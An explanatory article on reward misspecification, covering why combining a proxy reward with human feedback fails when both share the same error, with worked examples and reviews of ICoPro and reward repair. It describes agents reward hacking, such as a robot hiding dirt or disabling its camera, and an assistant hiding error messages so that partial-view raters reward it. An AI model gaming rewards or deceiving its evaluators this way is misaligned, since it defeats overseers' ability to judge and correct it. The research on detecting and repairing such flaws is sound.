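# When a proxy reward and human feedback share the same mistake: why combining them fails

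## Learning from a proxy reward and human feedback together

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For most tasks that matter to people, nobody can write down a formula for the score they actually want, so some training methods use two substitutes together. One is a proxy reward, a computable score that a designer writes or a program learns from data. The other is human feedback, people's judgements of the agent's behaviour, such as which of two attempts was better. Both are imperfect, and people combine them in the hope that each will make up for the other's errors.

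A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do in each situation, and a trajectory is the record of one run of that policy. The true reward, r*, is an unobserved score that measures how good a behaviour really is for the people concerned. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that r* is too complex to codify exactly, so any agent in practice optimises an approximation, or proxy. Some proxies are harmless. For example, one that doubles every true score differs from r* almost everywhere but leads to the same behaviour. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) therefore define a proxy as misspecified if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy for r*.

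The standard example comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They simulated cars merging onto a highway from an on-ramp. The goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the controlled car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a version in which the car never moves again and the commute times of the cars waiting on the ramp grow without limit. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward. Of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues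 built across four simulated tasks, five led to a drop in true reward.

### How comparisons become a reward

People find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to put a number on either. To turn such choices into a reward, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

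Here r(A) is the total reward along trajectory A. Suppose a clip of a car merging has a reward of 3 and a clip of a car stopped on the ramp has a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that 88 of 100 raters will choose the merging car. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it.

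Training adjusts r until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If 88 of 100 raters chose the merging car, the fitted difference in reward is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The resulting reward model can score trajectories that no rater has seen. If raters choose according to r*, with random errors of the kind the formula describes, then enough comparisons recover r* up to a constant. Fitting does not test whether raters choose this way, so the reward model reproduces their choices even when those choices are bad.

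Once trained, a reward model is itself a proxy reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of proxy now used for language models: reward models, fixed rules that check an answer against a known solution, and scores from another language model acting as a judge. Proxy rewards and human feedback are therefore not always clearly separate sources, since a proxy may have earlier human choices built into it.

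### Why people use both

Once a proxy reward exists, a computer can score millions of trajectories with it at almost no cost, whereas each human judgement takes time and money. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) needed ten seconds to five minutes for each pair of responses, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates about $1.30 per human comparison, based on the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset. In the same paper, comparisons that language models both wrote and judged cost one to two cents each. At those rates, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or 50,000 to 100,000 synthetic ones.

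The human judgements are noisy too. Two researchers on the same project independently labelled 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons, and random labelling would have produced about 50% agreement. Fifty items is a small sample, although the range from 60% to 80% includes the 63% agreement that an earlier study reported for its own helpfulness data.

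Each source also has drawbacks when used alone. A proxy reward given only for rare events, such as reaching a destination, makes learning very slow, and one given at every step is easy to get wrong. Learning only from human feedback takes more of people's time than most projects can get. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, argue that an agent should learn from both sources because their weaknesses are complementary.

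### Three ways to combine them

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. In the method of Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, a user watches the agent's best runs and marks stretches of unwanted behaviour. A neural network learns to predict those marks, and the agent then trains on

r = r_proxy + λ · r_human

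where the weight λ sets how much the feedback counts. One of their test cases is a small grid in which the proxy charges the agent for each step forward but not for turning. The agent turns on the spot and never reaches the goal, and the user's marks on repeated turns supply the missing penalty. This is a case where the human feedback contradicts the proxy outright, so the choice of λ matters a great deal. In the highway example, let the proxy score the stopped car 3 points above the merging car, and let the human term score the merging car 2 points higher. The stopped car wins for any λ below 1.5 and the merging car for any λ above it.

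Sums of this kind are common in the training of language models. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, added rule-based rewards for mathematics and code to reward model scores for general requests, though a language model, not people, judged the pairs used to train its helpfulness reward model. The company used the preference-based scores only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The terms in a sum can also differ in scale. For a language model that produces architectural layouts, *FLOORA* (2026) combines an unbounded reward model score with bounded scores from automatic checks. The developers had to normalise the reward model score first, which in effect meant choosing a second weight, and they note that normalising can alter the score's calibration.

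Instead of adding rewards, a designer can add the losses from each source, where a loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Pooling two sets of comparisons into one training set has the same effect, with each source's weight depending on how many items it contributes. Banerjee and colleagues tried such pools at a fixed budget of $13,000, and in nearly every case the mixture did worse on average than the better source alone. For one model on summarisation, the mixtures won between 52% and 56% of comparisons with reference answers, against 59% for the best purely human training set and 72% for the best synthetic one. They suggest that the weaker source may have diluted the stronger one.

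Another approach treats the two signals as evidence about r* and combines them by Bayes' rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model each piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options, where the chance of picking an option grows exponentially with its true reward. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model again. A proxy reward fits the scheme too: the designer chose that formula from among others because it seemed to produce good behaviour, an idea that goes back to work on inverse reward design. If the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once r* is fixed one tells nothing more about the other, their likelihoods multiply:

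P(r | proxy, choice) ∝ P(proxy | r) · P(choice | r) · P(r)

Suppose people want one of two things from the highway, short commutes or high speed for its own sake, and both are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that a designer would write down "average speed" with probability 0.3 if the aim were short commutes and 0.6 if it were speed. The proxy alone then makes speed twice as likely as short commutes. Now a rater chooses the merging car, which has probability 0.9 if people want short commutes and 0.2 if they want speed. The products are 0.27 and 0.12, so the probability that people want short commutes rises to about 69%. The assumed likelihoods determine the weight of each source, so no one has to pick a λ. But multiplying them assumes that the proxy and the rater's choice are independent given what people want, and the result is only as good as that assumption.

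This approach can carry an error forward. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that form an initial belief about the reward from human demonstrations and then refine it by asking for comparisons. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but give little attention to how close it passes to people. The robot's initial belief then contains that lapse, and the robot uses its early questions to correct it. Their method detects the features that the demonstrations covered badly and makes the initial belief deliberately vague about them. In simulation, it beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. It works because the later comparisons contain information about the neglected feature.

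The remaining method keeps the proxy as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

r = r_proxy + g

Any true reward can be written in this form, since g can always be the difference between r* and the proxy. In the highway example, the proxy puts the stopped car 3 points ahead. If 88% of raters choose the merging car, the total should put the merging car 2 points ahead, so g has to shift the difference by 5 points in its favour. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) fit g with a neural network through the Bradley-Terry model, and they present this as a way to avoid the hand-tuned weights of a sum. They standardise the proxy and still limit the correction at each step to between −1 and 1. On a simulated button-pressing task, their robot reached 100% success, whereas retraining a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20%. In these main experiments, a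 scripted teacher gave preferences based on the simulator's true reward, so the results show how well an accurate second source can repair a proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same additive form for what they call reward repair.

### Noise and bias

How much any of these methods can help depends on the kind of error in each source. Noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next and averages out, such as when a rater misclicks or can't decide between two similar clips. Bias is error in the same direction every time. The average-speed proxy has only bias, because it always gives the same trajectory the same score. Human judgements contain both noise and bias.

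Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how human comparisons would change if strain during annotation work shifted raters' preferences. If a fraction f of the judgements comes from raters whose probability of choosing A has moved by δ, the overall probability moves by f · δ. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that should split evenly splits 53 to 47. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to that split gives A a reward about 0.12 higher, when the two rewards should be equal. Whether strain has this effect in real annotation work is an open question, but the arithmetic applies to a consistent bias from any cause.

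More data reduces the random error but not the 3-point lean. With 100 independent judgements on that pair, the observed share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the lean is hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 judgements, the standard error falls to half a point, but the estimate converges on the wrong value, 53%.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports similar evidence from a simulation that corrupted the human ratings used to train a model for combining several automated judges' scores. With random errors of about 3 points in 30% of the ratings, the model still explained more than half of the variance in human preferences. Consistent shifts of up to 2 points and a narrowing of the rating scale did more damage, and the share fell below 40% at 50% contamination. Because the two figures come from different levels of contamination,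 they don't show how much more damage the consistent errors did.

A second source can reduce noise by adding observations, but it reduces bias only if it is biased differently, or not at all, in the cases where the first source goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues think the proxy reward and the human corrections are likely to go wrong in different situations and over different actions, so that each can correct the other. A rater who can see the on-ramp will object to the stopped car and so correct the average-speed proxy. A rater whose clip shows only the highway sees traffic flowing freely and also chooses the stopped car, so neither signal favours merging. The general claim examined here is that a proxy reward and human feedback can correct each other only where their errors differ.

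## What a shared mistake is, and why reweighting cannot remove it

The error of a source on a behaviour is the score it gives minus the true reward. For the proxy this is e_P(A) = r_P(A) − r\*(A), and for the person it is e_H(A) = r_H(A) − r\*(A). Here r_H(A) means the score that the person's judgements of A settle on once there are enough of them for the noise to average out. Because a source can have errors everywhere and still rank every behaviour correctly, the definition of a shared mistake concerns pairs. Behaviours A and B form a shared mistake if A is better but both sources score B higher:

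r\*(A) > r\*(B), but r_P(A) < r_P(B) and r_H(A) < r_H(B)

This happens only if each source's errors favour B by more than the true reward gap between A and B, that is, if e(B) − e(A) > r\*(A) − r\*(B) for both sources.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a similar definition for a single proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They also proved that if an agent can choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Each source will therefore almost certainly rank some pair wrongly, and whether combining them helps depends on whether they misrank the same pairs.

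### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Nobody has time to examine the room in detail after every training run, so the designer relies on a quicker test, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

Suppose the robot can clean the room, hide the dirt under a rug or do nothing. The proxy measures how much dirt a camera can see. A person gives feedback either from a photograph or after inspecting the room. The numbers are illustrative.

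| | Clean | Hide the dirt | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy (dirt visible to a camera) | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Person judging from a photograph | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Person inspecting the room | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The proxy overrates hiding by 8 points and underrates cleaning by 2, so its errors favour hiding by 10 points. The person with the photograph overrates hiding by 7 and underrates cleaning by 2, which favours hiding by 9. Cleaning is truly better by 8 points, so both sets of errors are large enough to rank hiding above cleaning.

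Suppose the proxy's score has weight w, between 0 and 1, and the person's score has weight 1 − w. With the photograph, cleaning scores 8 at every weight, and hiding scores 10w + 9(1 − w), or 9 + w. Hiding always wins, and changing w only changes its lead, which stays between one and two points.

If the person inspects the room instead, cleaning scores 10 − 2w and hiding scores 2 + 8w, so hiding wins only when w exceeds 0.8. At equal weights, cleaning wins 9 to 6. Tuning the weight is worthwhile here because one of the sources ranks the pair correctly.

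### Errors that are easy to confuse with a shared mistake

Noise can make both sources wrong on the same occasion. Suppose that each person who inspects the room presses the wrong button, and so sides with the proxy, in 10% of comparisons between cleaning and hiding. A majority of five independent people does so less than 1% of the time. But if the judges all work from photographs, adding more of them makes the mistake more common. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead for hiding means that 73% of them choose it. A majority of five then picks hiding about 88% of the time, and a larger panel does so even more often.

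*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for language models. If a developer averages n unbiased proxy rewards, the gap between the trained model's true reward and the best attainable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the proxies share the same flawed preferences, averaging can't close the gap. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that in practice averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of language models gave a smoother reward than a single model, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

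Two sources can also misjudge the same behaviour in opposite directions. For example, a person who inspects the room might be so annoyed by the trick that they score hiding at −6. The proxy's score for hiding is 8 points too high and this person's is 8 points too low, so the biases cancel and the average is 2, the true value.

Reward models are usually judged by ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the better answer higher. Two sources can have the same accuracy whether or not they share a mistake, because accuracy counts how many comparisons a source gets wrong, not which ones. The proxy and the person with the photograph each rank two of the robot's three pairs correctly. So does a person who inspects the room and gives cleaning 10, hiding 2 and doing nothing 3, whose only mistake is ranking doing nothing above hiding. Combining this person's scores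 with the proxy's puts all three pairs in the right order at any w between about 0.09 and 0.8. Combining the photograph scores with the proxy's gets only two of the three pairs right at any weight.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how much each error matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score has little effect on training if it is below the policy's current average or if the policy hardly ever produces that answer. An error can even help if the policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely the best one, because scoring the mediocre answer too low can keep training from stalling on it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to simulate the true reward. Even versions of ranking accuracy that allowed for these effects had a correlation below 0.4 with the gain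 in true reward. A shared mistake can therefore be harmless too, but the robot's is harmful because the proxy reward and the human feedback both give hiding their highest score.

### The unanimity argument

The result for the robot doesn't depend on the particular numbers or on using a weighted sum. It follows from three premises:

1. The rule for combining the sources gives each behaviour a score that depends only on its proxy score and its human score.
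2. If one behaviour scores higher than another with both sources, the rule gives it the higher combined score.
3. Both sources score the worse behaviour higher.

So the combined score is higher for the worse behaviour. The second premise holds for every weighted sum with positive weights, and for many other rules. For example, taking the lower of the two scores gives cleaning 8 and hiding 9, and multiplying them gives cleaning 64 and hiding 90. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests combining several rewards by averages, minimums or quantiles to make them harder to hack, but warns that some bad behaviours may affect all of them in a correlated way.

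Research on agents with several objectives relies on the same reasoning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the requirement that a combined score should rise with each objective as "quite a minimal constraint". This requirement lets a planner discard any policy that another policy matches on every objective and beats on at least one, before anyone chooses the weights. That is useful when the objectives are things the user wants, but when the scores are mistaken estimates of those things, the planner may discard the better policy.

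A negative weight breaks the second premise and can reverse the ranking. With a weight of −2 on the proxy and 3 on the photograph scores, cleaning gets 8 and hiding gets 7. This works only because hiding's lead is larger in the proxy. If the proxy had favoured hiding by one point and the person had favoured it by two, the same weights would have increased hiding's lead to four. Choosing good weights requires knowing which source overrates hiding more, and we can't learn that from the scores.

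Some methods keep a range of possible rewards instead of a single blend. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, designed one for sources that conflict, as when Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. They proved that following any reward in the resulting range yields at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original rewards. That guarantee does little to help the robot, since both rewards lead to hiding, which has a true reward of 2. They also point out that a robot can ask fewer questions when its sources agree. For example, a household robot needn't ask about using soap on the dishes if both sources favour it. They acknowledge that this is a problem when both agree on something undesirable.

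Doubting every agreement also has a drawback. In a simulated kitchen, two sources favoured baking another cake. A method with a much broader distribution over possible rewards failed to bake it, because that distribution still included rewards under which cakes were bad.

### Other comparisons can overturn the ranking

A reward model computes its scores from features that many behaviours share, so a judgement about one room can change the scores for another. Suppose people lifted the rug in twenty other rooms, found the dirt and objected. A model trained on all the comparisons may learn to penalise dirt under rugs. It could then rank cleaning above hiding in the photographed room too, although both sources ranked hiding higher there. The first premise then fails, because the combined score depends on other cases.

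Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a trained reward model can contradict a preference that every rater holds. They treat raters as voters and call a reward model Pareto optimal if it always respects such unanimous preferences. A linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, can violate this condition when fitted with the Bradley-Terry model. They note that earlier work had shown the condition holds when the model can give each answer any score, so the violations come from making different answers share features.

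Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this happens with one voter and three answers. The answers have feature values a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01), and the voter's reward is half the first feature plus the second. The voter scores a at 0.5, b at 0 and c at 0.005, and so prefers c to b. The fitted reward has two weights whose squares must add up to 1. Both comparisons involving a depend almost entirely on the first feature, while b and c differ by only 0.01 on each feature. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, which gives c a score of about −0.01 and ranks it below b. With several voters, their disagreements limit the size of the weights in much the same way.

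Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their weights. A quadratic reward can fail with only eight answers and three voters. In their example, the voters agree unanimously on only one pair, and the fitted reward reverses that preference. Under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the answers in each compared pair are the same distance apart in feature space and the differences between them cover all directions evenly.

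These reversals seem to be uncommon in real data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) used data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A linear Bradley-Terry reward trained on 500 such groups reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences, compared with 22.71% of those held by only a majority. The voters were all people, and the data do not show which unanimous preferences were mistaken, so the 2.24% measures only how often training reverses unanimous preferences.

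A reversal can also make a ranking wrong or correct it. Training overturned a correct ranking in the three-answer example, but it would correct a wrong one in the rug example, because people in the other rooms had seen the hidden dirt. The correction comes from their judgements, which are not part of the two scores for the photographed room.

### Errors can cancel along a trajectory

Many methods score each step separately, and a wrong score on one step need not make the total wrong. The best-known case is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for each step:

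r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action that takes the agent from state s to state s′, Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 while a cupboard is open and 0 otherwise. Opening the cupboard adds 9 points. Closing it on the next step subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so the total is unchanged. If both sources contain this error, both will overrate a clip that ends with the cupboard open but will score the full run correctly.

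*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the terms cancel between successive steps. Over a long run, if the discount is below 1 and Φ is bounded, only the value of Φ at the starting state remains. That value is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But few errors have this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 result that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, potential shaping is the only change to step rewards guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment. Other errors may cancel in a particular environment, but there is no general reason to expect it.

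We can tell that two errors cancel only if we know that the later steps follow and how they are scored. The unanimity argument should therefore use totals for whole runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for preferences between whole trajectories instead of shorter segments, partly to avoid problems with how people judge segments. The robot's scores are also totals for whole runs, so no later steps remain to cancel the error.

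### Subtracting a known bias

If the designer knows that the camera overrates hidden dirt by 8 points, they can subtract 8 from the proxy's score for hiding. The corrected proxy gives 8, 2 and 0, so cleaning wins whenever the proxy's weight exceeds one seventh, even if nobody corrects the photograph scores. A rough estimate is enough, because at equal weights the uncorrected scores are 8 for cleaning and 9.5 for hiding, and subtracting anything between 1.5 and 9.5 points from hiding restores the correct order of all three behaviours. But the designer has to know that hiding should be marked down, because the two sets of scores are equally consistent with hiding really being better.

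Correcting human feedback in this way requires a model of how people make errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions about people's behaviour, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in this model, so improving the model improves the inferred reward. Without further assumptions, however, an algorithm can't learn both this model and what people value from their choices alone.

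In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied feedback from people who see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. Lang and colleagues found that an algorithm that knows exactly what the person sees and believes can sometimes recover the true reward of every run, up to a constant. In other cases, several different rewards fit the feedback equally well.

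The robot illustrates the second outcome. Suppose the photographs of a cleaned room and of a room with hidden dirt are identical, and the person thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot cleaned. Their score for the photograph is then 0.9 times the value of cleaning plus 0.1 times the value of hiding. The true values of 10 and 2 give a score of 9.2, but so do values of 9 for cleaning and 11 for hiding, so even an algorithm with a perfect model of this person can't tell which behaviour is better. A judgement from someone who had looked under the rug would help, but more photographs of the same kind wouldn't.

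## Two methods that count on the sources failing in different places

Two recent methods combine a proxy reward with human feedback, even though a designer usually can't know in advance where either will go wrong. ICoPro trains an agent on a proxy while people correct some of its actions, and Preference-Based Reward Repair uses people's comparisons to fix the proxy itself. Both did well in experiments, but in most of them the feedback came from programs, so what the results show about shared mistakes depends on how the researchers built those programs.

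### How ICoPro works

Jiang and colleagues developed ICoPro (Iterative learning from Corrective actions and Proxy rewards). The agent has a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. In each state, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training cycles through three steps.

In the data collection step, the agent acts in its environment, usually for 5,000 time steps in video games and 1,000 in a driving task. A labeller then sees segments of the run, each 25 steps long in the games and 10 in the driving task. For each segment, the labeller can pick a moment and supply a better action, or pass the segment if every action looks good. The labeller corrects at most 1% of the agent's steps.

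The fine-tuning step adjusts the Q-function to fit all the corrections collected so far, using what is called a margin loss. If a_L is the labeller's action in state s, then

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_L), where m(a) = 0 if a = a_L and 0.05 otherwise

Suppose accelerating has a Q-value of 1.20 and braking has 1.00, and the labeller says to brake. The loss is 1.25 − 1.00 = 0.25, and it reaches zero once braking's Q-value is at least 0.05 higher than that of every other action. Fine-tuning stops when the agent's top action matches the correction in more than 98% of the corrected states.

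The propagation step brings in the proxy through standard reinforcement learning losses, which move each Q-value towards the proxy reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. These losses also spread the effect of a correction back to the states that lead up to it. The margin loss still applies to the corrected states, so that the agent doesn't forget the corrections. It also applies to uncorrected states, where the labeller's action is replaced by a pseudo-label, the action that a recent frozen copy of the Q-function ranks highest. At the start of this step, the frozen copy has just been trained on the corrections, so pseudo-labels can extend them to similar states without more labelling. The two kinds of loss have equal weight, although Jiang and colleagues note that a designer who expects one source to be worse could weight them unequally.

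They expect the combination to work because the flaws in the two signals "probably do not lie in the same state-action space regions".

Jiang and colleagues don't report a test of what happens when the proxy reward and the labeller are wrong in the same place, but the losses determine the outcome. If the proxy rewards a bad action and the labeller sees nothing wrong with it, the labeller passes the segment without correcting it. ICoPro then pseudo-labels those states, as it does any state without a correction, with the action that the Q-function already ranks highest. That is the bad action, and the margin loss pushes its Q-value to at least 0.05 above the alternatives.

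### What the ICoPro experiments tested

Jiang and colleagues wrote five proxies for the driving task, which is set on a busy five-lane highway. The most detailed one rewards high speed and lane changes and penalises slow driving and crashes, while the sparsest only penalises crashes. Their simulated labeller was a program trained on the most detailed proxy, and it crashed in 10% of its episodes. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro converged to the labeller's level of driving under all five proxies, whereas agents trained on a proxy alone were unstable and often settled on worse driving. The proxies leave out or reweight parts of the labeller's reward, but none rewards an event that the labeller's reward penalises.

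They also ran ICoPro on ten Atari video games and measured success by the game's own score. The proxy kept only the sign of each change in the score, so any gain counted as 1 and any loss as −1. The table gives average scores in four of the games with the larger of two label budgets. "Labels alone" is an agent that only imitates the corrections.

| Game | Labeller | Proxy alone | Labels alone | ICoPro | Labeller's training steps | ICoPro's training steps |
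|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66.05 | 1.99 | 21.39 | 61.52 | 10 million | 0.5 million |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 758 | 1,275 | 4.6 million | 2 million |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 5 million | 2 million |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 5 million | 2 million |

Using both sources helped most in Boxing. In Seaquest, ICoPro beat its labeller, but in Alien, imitating the corrections alone worked just as well. In Hero, with 8,000 labels instead of 16,000, ICoPro scored 17,863, less than the proxy alone.

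An appendix by Jiang and colleagues explains that the Atari labellers had learned to play from the same signed rewards that served as the proxy. The Boxing labeller's score of 66.05 is therefore what the proxy alone produces after 10 million steps of training. The ICoPro agent got close to that score in 500,000 steps because the corrections passed on some of the benefit of the longer training. This large reduction in training steps isn't evidence that the labels corrected an error in the proxy. In all ten games, the labeller had trained at least twice as long as the agent it taught.

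In Hero, this design builds in a shared mistake. Rescuing a miner earns 1,000 points and shooting a critter earns 50, but the proxy gives 1 for either. Other things being equal, shooting two critters gets a higher proxy reward than rescuing one miner, even though the miner is worth ten times as much in the game's score. A labeller that learned from the proxy was trained towards the same ranking. No agent in the comparison trained on the actual score, so the results don't show how much this mistake hurt performance.

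Jiang and colleagues also tested two kinds of errors in the labels. In one test, they replaced some of the labeller's corrections with random actions. ICoPro still performed well when less than 25% of the corrections were random, and at 50% it could do much better than the labeller whose corrections it received. But these errors were random, so the labeller's intended action stands out when there are enough corrections. Boxing has 18 possible actions, so if half of the corrections are random, the intended action still appears about 53% of the time and each of the others about 3%.

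The other test used weaker labellers, which chose worse moments to correct as well as worse actions. In Pong, the weakest labeller scored about −15, and the agent it taught scored above +10. However, more corrections from a bad labeller could make the agent worse. If the errors had been pure noise, more corrections should have helped, so these labellers were probably biased. Pong is also an easy test of whether a proxy can make up for such a bias. Every point is worth 1, so the signed proxy equals the actual score, and the test combined a flawed labeller with a perfect proxy.

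The experiments with people provide better evidence that feedback can correct a proxy. In Seaquest, a player should rescue divers, but the proxy never rewards this correctly. With fewer than 500 human corrections, ICoPro produced an agent that rescued 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 for the agent trained with the simulated labeller and 2.1 for an agent that only imitated the human corrections. ICoPro needed 100,000 training steps with the human corrections and 4.6 million with the simulated labeller. People could see that the divers mattered, so their corrections contained information that the proxy lacked.

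In the driving task, the human labellers supplied less independent information about safety. The proxy penalised only crashes, and the written instructions described the same reward, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Labellers were also told to drive as fast as they could without crashing and to overtake where possible. The resulting car averaged a speed of 29.02 out of a maximum of 30 and crashed in 22% of episodes. A car that only imitated the human corrections crashed in 41%.

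In their conclusion, Jiang and colleagues leave it to future theoretical work to determine which assumptions about the flaws in the proxy and in the corrections would guarantee a gain from combining them.

### How Preference-Based Reward Repair works

ICoPro needs people who can supply a better action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this as a restrictive requirement, and their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, needs only people who can say which of two runs is better. It starts from a proxy and a reference policy, which is an earlier or trusted policy that needn't be very good. It then learns a correction g to add to the proxy, repeating four steps:

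1. Train a policy on the current reward, which is the unmodified proxy in the first round.
2. Record runs of this policy and runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask for a preference between every run of one and every run of the other.
4. Fit g again from scratch, using all the preferences collected so far.

Each round of the traffic task has 19 runs of each policy and therefore 361 comparisons. Each round of a task about pandemic lockdowns has 79 runs of each policy and 6,241 comparisons.

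The reference policy matters because a policy that exploits the proxy tends to produce similar runs. In one test environment, a robot should water all the tomatoes in a small garden by visiting each one. If the robot visits the sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, so the proxy rewards it for staying there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried Cao and colleagues' residual method, which compares runs of the current policy with each other, and the robot kept heading for the sprinkler. Its runs differed mainly in how many of the three tomatoes along the way it watered, so the correction raised the reward for visiting those three, and the robot never explored the rest of the garden.

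The other new part is the loss for fitting g. It has three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻

- L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For each comparison, it adds −log of the probability that the repaired reward, r_proxy + g, assigns to the recorded choice.
- L⁺ is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over the agreement set, which contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks in the same order as the recorded preference. Here g(A) is the total correction along run A.
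- L⁻ is the average of g(A)² over the disagreement set, which contains all the other pairs, where A is the run that the rater preferred.

In the earlier highway example, where the raters can see the on-ramp and mostly choose the merging car, L_pref is smallest when g shifts the reward difference by 5 points in that car's favour. L_pref is the same whether g does this by raising the merging car's reward, lowering the stopped car's, or both. L⁻ penalizes changes to the merging car's reward, so most of the correction comes from lowering the stopped car's reward.

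Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer to lower rewards because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that scores some bad behaviour too highly. In one racing game, for example, an agent loops through checkpoints instead of finishing. Shang and colleagues found a related effect when training on tasks with checkable answers: giving some reward for partly correct answers could impede learning. The repair method also works with proxies that set rewards too low. In the garden, a proxy that penalised visits to some of the tomatoes needed more preferences to repair, but the robot eventually came close to the best possible performance.

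The penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of pairs in the agreement set, so the penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate. This is meant to let the method eventually learn the true reward, even if the assumptions behind the penalties are wrong.

### What Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved and measured

They proved that total regret, the true reward lost over all rounds by not following the best policy, grows no faster than √T after T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per round then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds reduce it to a tenth. The bound matches, up to a constant, an earlier one for learning a reward from preferences alone. In tests on three small random environments over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of training, but the algorithm used a much narrower confidence margin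 than the theorem requires.

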